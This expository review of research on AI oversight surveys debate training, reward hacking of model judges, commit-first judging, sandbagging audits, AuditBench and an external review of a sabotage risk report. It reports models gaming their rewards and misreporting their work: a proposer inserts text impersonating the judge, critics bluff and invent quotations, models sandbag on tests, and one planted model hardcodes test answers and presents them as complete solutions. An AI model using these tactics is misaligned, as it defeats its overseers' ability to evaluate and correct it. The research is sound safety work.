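*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training debaters. An attempt in 2023 had found no significant effect. The researchers used questions about stories the judge could not read, as Michael and colleagues had done. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. The untrained judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, so the researchers first trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments to make it less easily persuaded.

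At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate to its end from each one and recorded how confident the judge was in the debater's side. Training then made the more persuasive speech more likely. This process never used the correct answers, yet the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the course of debate training. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, raising the share of verdicts in their favour from 36% to about half, but the judge became no more accurate.

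By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' improvement also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

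The most informative comparison separated the opponent's replies from the mere presence of a second side. Arnesen and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy under four procedures:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate sessions, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants together, neither of whom had seen the other's case | 75% |
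| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate came from giving the judge the case for both answers. Judges were also as accurate when each side spoke only once, with no chance to reply, as when each side had two turns. There was little sign that refutation, which the 2018 proposal depends on, affected the outcome. When the judge can't see the story, a second advocate helps simply by quoting passages that the first left out. Elasky and colleagues later found that a second consultant brought no such benefit when the judge could see everything.

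An opponent may still have mattered during training. A baseless claim looks worse next to a well-supported one, so debaters had less to gain from making it. Arnesen and colleagues think this may explain the last two points.

### A critic in training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved to problems with no hidden text and no assigned sides. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as another's rewards. Reward hacking means earning those rewards without doing the task properly. Each round of training went as follows:

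1. The proposer solved a competition-style mathematics problem and gave a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
4. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

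A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which could reason privately before writing, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect companies to use each generation of models to supervise the training of the next.

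For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic, and again with rewards based on the correct answers. The other runs used those answers only to measure progress. The table gives the highest accuracy on the held-back problems.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

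Training on correct answers shows roughly how much the model could have learned. The critic's contribution is usually expressed as a share of that potential:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% is uncertain because the 77.3% peak comes from a single run. If that peak were one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it were one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

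### Why the two points matter less than what came after

Without a critic, accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the rewards kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

With the critic, stopping training at the wrong time lowered the score much less, which matters more than two extra points at the peak. A developer would use a model judge mainly for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research. On those tasks, the rewards would rise both while the model was improving and while it was learning to fool the judge, and the developer couldn't tell when the change happened. The developer therefore wouldn't know when to stop training to get the 72.6%.

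The transcripts show how the unopposed proposer fooled the judge. It began inserting comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but impersonation did not become common.

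Tricks like these carry over easily to new problems, because a sentence that impersonates the judge can work on any problem, while a method for counting arrangements helps only with some. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap was much smaller for the model that learned from the judge. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

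Simpler remedies did not work. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than the ordinary baseline did. Dividing solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn during training was no better than having no critic.

Debate training took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer. Its success was also measured only by final answers, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct. The judge was instructed to decide on the same basis.

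### Holding the critic back

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer arguments. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. A proposer that loses whatever it writes gets no useful information about which answers are right.

They attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. To offset this, they penalised critiques that exceeded a word limit, set at 50, 100 or 150 in different runs. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The drawback is that some mistakes take more than 150 words to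 explain to a judge who could not have found them, and these are among the mistakes for which the judge most needs a critic.

Even short critiques contained a lot of bluster, including bold type, capitals and claims of catastrophic flaws. Most runs used the "Honest Broker" instructions, which told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but the reward eventually overrode the instructions. By the end, the critic rarely conceded anything and behaved the same way as one told never to concede.

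A critic that objects to almost every program may be acceptable for training. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they do not mind if it lies as long as the proposer's answers improve. But the manager, who cannot read code, could not use this critic to review payroll programs without struggling to separate the real bugs from the false objections.

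A further experiment suggests that the critic could assess solutions better than it could convey its assessment to the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on solutions from a fixed proposer, using the correct answers to determine its reward. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for moving the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

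### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also handicapped the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems itself. Hacking came faster, and adding a rebuttal, in which the proposer answered the critique, now made a difference. The judge's performance held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy almost matched its accuracy under the normal judge with a critique alone.

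The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, as Elasky and colleagues had also found in experiments without training. One explanation for the difference between the judges is that the handicapped judge faced a worse critic. Under that judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, which gave the proposer errors to correct. The rebuttals were also poorly reasoned, with capitals and accusations of their own, but the handicapped judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal.

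In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training restored its accuracy to about the usual peak, with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. They describe this as a fairly mild test. A model with a deceptive aim of its own might hold on to it more firmly. Two such models could also work together to fool the judge, and debate gives a reliable signal only when both sides are trying to win.

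### Better answers from a misled judge

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, also trained one model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker judge, but its results were more troubling. The proposer's answers improved over training, and with the weaker of two judges they improved more than without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In longer debates, the critic sometimes approved a solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

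A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most right answers, but a right answer still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours being right. If the critic learned to win every time, as it nearly did in Google DeepMind's unrestricted runs, the proposer would have nothing left to learn from.

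The tasks differed too. The concurrent experiment used Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, and problems that it could mostly solve from the start. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, somewhat more than 500 words, which made the task harder. A model under such a limit can improve by learning to use its tokens better, without learning any new mathematics. Google DeepMind's model had harder problems and no such limit, and it had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions.

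The limit on critiques is probably just as important. Both teams found that a critic allowed to write at length misled the judge by bluffing, and only Google DeepMind's main runs penalised it for doing so. The concurrent experiment also had only one run of each kind, so its rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the critic's behaviour, which appeared with both judges.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

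Training runs are expensive, and a poor result may come from the training method instead of the debate rules. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a substitute for training called best-of-N. The model writes many answers to a question, and the researchers pick the one the judge rates highest. The model's weights never change, but picking from more answers imitates training it harder to get high ratings from the judge.

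The researchers extended this to both the proposer and the critic. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then simulate a skilled critic by favouring the critiques that lowered each solution's score most, and a skilled proposer by favouring the solutions that scored best despite the critiques. This took about 52,500 texts per question and cost around $500, so they tested only 28 questions, on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean.

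On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on the puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more room to reason was more useful than giving it an opponent.

Making the critic more skilled had no measurable benefit. A randomly chosen critique helped about as much as the most damaging one. Arcadia Alignment treats this result as inconclusive because there were too few questions to detect a small benefit. Skilled critics did help on some programming questions, usually by finding an input on which the program failed.

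One of these critiques shows how a judge can be right for the wrong reason. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. The critic chose a line of three points with the walk starting in the middle, and said that the correct average was 4 but the program gave 6. The judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the correct average is 5, not the critic's 4. The first step always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average.

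The finding about skilled critics and Google DeepMind's preliminary result that a critic must learn alongside the proposer could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Best-of-N selects separately for each question, so it cannot find a trick that works everywhere, such as impersonating the judge. Long training can find such tricks, and a proposer trained for long enough against an unchanging critic may learn what that critic always misses. The strongest selection in these tests picked the best of only 20 solutions. Arcadia Alignment regards success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a debate format to work in training.

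### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

These experiments use simpler protocols than those theorists have proposed to deal with obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which the critic assigns probabilities to parts of the proposer's argument instead of looking for the flaw. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories. Larger models judged whether the final subclaims were true.

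Neither side learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50%, even though it could read the story. The proposer's rewards stayed around zero or below, and its behaviour barely changed. It often split a claim into parts that were barely related to the claim, so a verdict on one part was little evidence about the whole.

Guan and Hou argue that the theory's incentives do not translate into behavior that ordinary training can find. They also say that their results do not refute the theory, and this second claim is better supported. The proof assumes a proposer that can divide an argument sensibly and a critic with similar knowledge, but these models could fill neither role. The researchers also trained the critic to give accurate probabilities, using the larger models' verdicts, instead of having it lose whatever the proposer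 gained. The debates were too shallow to hide a flaw in, so the experiment did not test obfuscation. The main practical lesson is that a fair test would need far more computing power, since the 8-billion-parameter model needed four days for 120 rounds of training.

### Models that hold back on some topics

In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied exploration hacking, in which a model holds back during training, as UK AISI's safety case had warned. They used models that underperformed on a chosen topic but not on others.

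Training improved performance on the chosen topic, but weaker judges and longer debates both slowed the improvement. In the experiment on longer debates, improvement slowed because progress on other topics no longer carried over to the chosen one. In models without the tendency to underperform, it carried over almost completely. Clever concealment was not the main cause, since the models were bad at hiding what they were doing and judges tended to penalise them for it.

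Brown and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice questions, and did not try realistic countermeasures. Their result is still a warning about average scores, because a developer could see overall accuracy rise during debate training and miss a subject on which the model had hardly improved.

### A judge that answers first

All these experiments kept the judge's method fixed, but a judge can also be made harder to fool. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a simple change to the method, after first showing how badly training can go without it. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the results. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

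Adding more judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different companies still accepted 55% of wrong answers, even though all three had to approve. Telling the judge to work out the problem for itself while looking at the proposed answer did not help much either, and it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and then accept only a match. The judge could see the proposed answer in both cases, but writing down its own answer first kept the proposed one from shaping its calculation.

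A judge that commits to an answer first can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer. This version also worked as a source of training rewards and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but it did not make the model better at mathematics.

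The conditions were unusually favourable. Zhou had prevented the proposer from reasoning before it answered, so it got only 20% of the problems right, while the judge could solve 93% of them. Oversight is difficult when the proposer knows more than the judge. On programming problems, a weaker judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did worse when it committed to an answer first. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, such as numbers.

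Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs, and a search kept those that scored best on visible tests and in Claude Opus 4.8's assessment. Hidden tests then showed which of the high-scoring programs were faulty. Two of the four tasks were too easy to produce any. The table gives the results for the other two, each with two runs of 96 programs.

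| Task | The judge's own solution | Faulty programs with high scores, usual judge | Faulty programs with high scores, judge commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | Right | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | Wrong | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the usual judge noticed the faulty line, described what it did and praised it. Having the judge commit to its own solution first removed the problem, because the solution it wrote was correct. That may have been partly luck, since the same judge solved the task only once when Gozel asked it three more times. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it three times out of three, and the search rarely fooled it even under the usual method.

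On the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly written durations. The search then favoured programs with the same fault. In one run, the final programs got close to perfect scores but were exactly as accurate as the judge's faulty solution. So a proposer that learns to make the judge's mistakes can still hack a judge who commits first.

A developer can check for this in advance by having the judge attempt sample tasks with known answers. This check cost Gozel a few pence. Few developers seem to have the judge commit to its own answer first. Gozel examined 24 standard judge set-ups in eight popular testing tools, and none did so. Nine told the judge to reason step by step with the answer in view, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's experiment.

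Zhou and Gozel did not include a critic, so it remains unclear whether committing to an answer first would also protect a judge from a critic's bluffs. The manager cannot write a payroll program, so the method could help only with small parts of the manager's problem. For example, the manager could work out one employee's pay from the contract before looking at the program's figure, and would then be less likely to accept a plausible but wrong figure.

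### What determines how quickly a judge gives way

If judges differ in how well they resist, the reason could be the gap in ability between the judge and the model in training, as in Engels and colleagues' estimates for debate. It could also be the judge's own skill, regardless of which model it is judging. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared these explanations by training two small models on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 pairings and without critics.

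Wang measured the share of wrong answers that each judge came to accept after initially being able to reject them. This share was lower for judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start (rank correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). It was also lower for the larger judge within each family of models. These results agree with Google DeepMind's finding that a handicapped judge starts accepting wrong answers sooner.

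Speed was harder to explain. In one comparison, a judge with 3 billion parameters reached the halfway point after about 26 training steps against a model about a sixth of its size. A judge with 7 billion took about 90 steps against a model about a fifth of its size. If the gap determined the speed, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long as the larger one. A second planned comparison pointed the same way, but across all 12 pairings, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap.

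In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the proposer, and the one smaller judge was about as good at the problems as its proposer. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges with less knowledge than the proposer. It does show that size is a poor guide when choosing between judges from different developers. Against the same small proposer, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers they could have rejected at the start.

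## Audits by opposing teams and the value of access to internals

None of the critics in the experiments so far could look inside the model they were arguing against. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) suggests a version of debate that allows this. Each debater can question earlier versions of its opponent while the judge watches, and can examine the opponent with transparency tools, methods for working out what a neural network is computing. A debater that finds signs of deception in its opponent can win by showing them to the judge. This access might expose a lie or a suspicion of being tested that the proposer has kept out of its text, but it would not help with an obfuscated argument whose flaw even the proposer cannot locate.

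Hubinger was unsure that debaters could learn to use the tools. A debater would have to learn how to inspect another model, what to look for, and that inspection can help it win debates. To practise catching deception, it would need deceptive models, which the training is supposed to avoid producing. The rules of debate also require the second debater to defend an answer it considers less likely, so a check for deception would have to tolerate some insincere argument.

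No one appears to have published a full test of the proposal. The nearest evidence comes from audits in which one team trains a test model to hide something and another team tries to find out what it is hiding. The training supplies the deceptive examples that Hubinger's debaters would lack. The audited model does not argue back, and usually no non-expert has to decide whom to believe. But audits do test whether a critic with access to internals can find the hidden problem and has good reason to trust the finding, and the critic can help a judge only if both are true.

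### Five models, two of them hiding ability

Taylor, Black and colleagues ran such an audit at the UK AI Security Institute, with partners at Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one is able to. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could reach users with too few.

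A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests, which covered reasoning, programming, science, computer security and noughts and crosses. Cedar and Oak sandbagged, meaning they held back on at least one test, while Baobab, Maple and Yew did not. A blue team of the same size received the models' weights and test results and had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging. It could compare each model with a small one that it knew to be harmless, but not with the other four, because a real auditor would usually have only one model to examine.

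A referee acted much like the judge in a debate. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to the three harmless ones. The referee also scored how legible the evidence was, and the blue team lost if any accusation scored below 4 out of 7, even if the accusation was correct.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Nobody told them their results between the phases.

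| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Auditors' estimate, first phase | Auditors' estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors classified only Oak correctly, and afterward they wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but wrongly cleared Oak. Trusting all five models would have given three correct classifications. The auditors' estimates probably overstate how sure they were, since they could not win without reaching 90%, but they still accused every harmless model and cleared the one that was holding back most.

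### Why the auditors ignored a correct signal

The auditors did have evidence against Cedar in the first phase from linear probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's activations into a score. To build the probes, the auditors told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and recorded how the activations differed. They then calculated the score while the model took the tests.

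Cedar's scores were high on many of the tests, both in the middle of the network and at its end, and compared with both ordinary conversation and the trusted model. No other model had such a consistent pattern. Later analysis confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher when it was holding back than when it was working at full ability, even among questions it answered correctly. The auditors had found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, so this evidence depended on access to its internals.

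The auditors gave the probes little weight because they could not tell what the probes were measuring. A probe derived from short true and false statements might respond to something else when applied to exam answers. The auditors checked for this by telling the models to underperform and seeing whether the probe scores rose. Oak's probe failed the check, so they discarded it. They were right to do so, because it turned out to carry no useful signal.

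Other probes gave false alarms. Baobab and Oak often used double negatives and tended to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, both of which raised their scores. The auditors noticed this but had no straightforward way to correct for it. Maple's scores also looked high, but only because the auditors had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set.

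Choosing a baseline for probe scores is a general problem. Auditors need examples of the model being honest to know what a normal score looks like, and with an untrusted model they cannot be sure they have any. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors could have gained some confidence, but not indisputable evidence, by studying which words set off the probes. A judge cannot test a high probe score directly, as they could test an input that makes a program fail by running it. Even the experts who built these probes did not know how much to trust them.

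### How harmless models came to look guilty

Most errors in the first phase were false alarms, and the probes caused only some of them. The auditors also used AI agents to read transcripts. One agent noticed that Baobab had answered 49.9% of the science questions correctly and suggested that it was aiming for a score that looked neither weak nor strong. The agent also treated garbled arithmetic as deliberate nonsense.

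Yew was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made it look larger, so the auditors expected it to be more capable and became suspicious when it wasn't. They noted, for example, that it repeated commands that had already failed, as weak models often do.

The auditors also reasoned that a sandbagging model might improve sharply if they found the right prompt. But harmless models improved too, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task, and different models responded to different prompts. The auditors never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

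The auditors had done better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. They caught one of two sandbaggers, had some suspicion of the other, and accused none of the harmless models. But none of those harmless models had odd habits, and most real models have some, so the false alarms in the main game are probably more realistic.

The auditors' best method depended on being allowed to train the models. They trained a model on one worked example from a test and measured how much its score rose. Cedar improved on test after test, which convinced them that it had been holding back. The same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the test where it was sandbagging, but the auditors ran out of time to try it there. They had trained Oak only on examples from other tests, which didn't raise its score on that test, so they cleared the model.

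Even this method produced a false alarm when one worked example raised Baobab's science score by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They advise developers to train models briefly on examples from a test before relying on its result. This would measure the model's ability more accurately, but it would not show whether the model had been hiding that ability.

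The game had one team of auditors and ten models, including those in the trial, so its scores are a poor guide to how often audits succeed. The red team had also trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so they did not need to reason about holding back, and the auditors had one fewer way to catch them. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might leave more traces, or might resist retraining better than these did.

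Concealment seems to have mattered a great deal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human auditor and an AI agent examine five models. Anthropic researchers had trained three of them to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and the other two were harmless. The pair identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model.

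### AuditBench

A team of people can play the same auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, which made it possible to repeat each audit many times and change one tool at a time.

The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and made four versions of each, giving 56 models. One behaviour was to flatter every user, and another was to favour Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy. A third appeared when the model could not solve a programming problem. It wrote the answers to the known test cases into the program and presented the result as a complete solution. A payroll program written this way would pass a trial run on last month's data and fail on the next month's. The researchers also trained all the models not to admit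 to their behaviours.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

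| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply from given opening words, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
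| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's input and output text. They get the model to write outside its usual role as an assistant, where it may reveal things it has learned not to say. They made no difference until a helper model supplied a wide range of prompts.

Only the last row of the table covers a white-box tool, meaning one with access to the model's internals. Four other white-box tools did better, but their benefit depended on how the researchers had made the test model. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. Across all five white-box tools, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the milder training against admitting the behaviour, but hardly changed on the equivalent conversation-trained models. With the stronger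 training against admitting it, white-box tools lowered success by 3 to 4 points. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

The averages obscure differences between individual cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, because several of the features concerned regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so the useful clue in the internals was also available without access to them.

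Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and detected the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the two easier versions.

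### Having the evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the audits that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never used it. When the agent could choose the opening words of a reply, it often picked words the audited model would probably have written anyway. This explains much of the benefit of the helper model, which generated varied prompts without the agent having to think of them.

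A tool could also distract the agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found the model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but they found the model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. The tool for making models more honest harmed the audits more, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent spent its time investigating them.

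In other audits, the agent saw the right evidence but did not understand it. In the audit of the model that faked its programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It is much easier to recognise that a clue fits a known explanation than to think of the explanation.

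The human auditors in the sandbagging game had a similar problem with Cedar, where they had the right signal but left it out of their verdict. Stronger agents may use their tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. Their investigator was a small model even by the standards of the time, so the low scores for white-box tools partly reflect the investigator's limits.

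AuditBench does not measure false alarms. Every one of its models had a planted behaviour, so the agent was never tested on a harmless model, and nine wrong guesses did not lower its score if the tenth was right. A person relying on this auditor would receive ten accusations and have to work out which, if any, was true. The sandbagging game penalised auditors for false alarms, and these were their most common error. A tool that helps an agent think of more possibilities could therefore raise the agent's score on AuditBench while making its advice worse.

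### When internals mattered more

Anthropic reported more encouraging results for access to internals in 2025. Its researchers built an agent that could chat with a model, read its activations and search its training data. They tested the agent on a single model with a hidden goal, which three of four human teams had found in an earlier test. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and usually failed because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

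Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. In one audit, the agent suspected from the activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed it by talking to the model. Anthropic's finding seems to conflict with AuditBench, but the model in the 2025 test had learned its behaviour from invented documents, and AuditBench also found white-box tools most useful on models trained that way. Access to the training data may have helped as much as access to the activations. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same model, so the results may not carry over to other models.

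Access to internals was less useful in later work on behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising responses from language models and tested possible explanations by editing the prompts. Agents then had to predict what each edit would do. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than those that read only the transcript.

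Which tools look useful may also depend on how well the researchers built their test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that planting a behaviour can also make a model lose some of its knowledge, repeat itself in conversation or stop explaining its answers. An auditor might then fail because the model can no longer hold a normal conversation, or succeed because the training left obvious traces in its activations. Researchers would learn little from either result about auditing a working system.

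Researchers retrained 80 test models that others had released, keeping each hidden rule but preserving more of the model's general ability. The logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model would predict from a partly finished calculation, improved most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered the most general ability. Across 19 models from another collection, it also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Test models that have lost general ability may therefore make some white-box tools look worse than they are.

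The relationship was less consistent when Wang and colleagues audited 163 versions of their own models, in which they had planted medical biases based on a patient's race, gender or age. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but altering activations to make the model more honest made the age bias harder to find. Among models with the racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more of the bias in their activations, while among models with the gender bias, those that had kept better conversation skills revealed less. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that preserving a model's abilities by itself changes the result of an audit.

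The value of access to internals in these studies therefore depends on the planted behaviour, the training and the auditor. No result shows that a critic with access to activations reliably beats one who questions the model well. But several audits succeeded because the auditor got an idea from the internals and could then confirm it by talking to the model. This use is more modest than presenting activations to a judge as proof, and it gives the judge evidence in ordinary language.

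### Reviewing a real system

With a real system, nobody knows in advance what the auditors should find. The closest thing to a contest over a real system is an outside review of the developer's own safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by an internal team and one by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

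METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied mostly on documents and Anthropic's answers to questions. METR saw the full report, including passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, as well as a draft of the internal review and samples of data from earlier tests. It could also question the company in writing and in calls. The evidence METR lists does not include access to the models' weights or activations, which Anthropic could examine itself. METR was therefore in roughly the position of a judge who can question an expert but not repeat the expert's measurements.

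METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down deceptive or otherwise misaligned reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to leave such reasoning out of its text while still acting on it, and much of the case for safety relied on reading that text. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

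This is the clearest correction in any of the reviews. The error came to light because METR knew which fact the argument depended on and asked for the evidence, not because it inspected the model. Anthropic, which had the records, then discovered that its first answer was unsafe to rely on. Someone who had seen only the model's outputs could not have checked that answer.

The review changed other parts of the report too. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic dealt with more of the original ones than the drop in totals indicates. These counts show that the company responded to criticism, but without known correct answers to check against, they can't show that the final report was closer to the truth.

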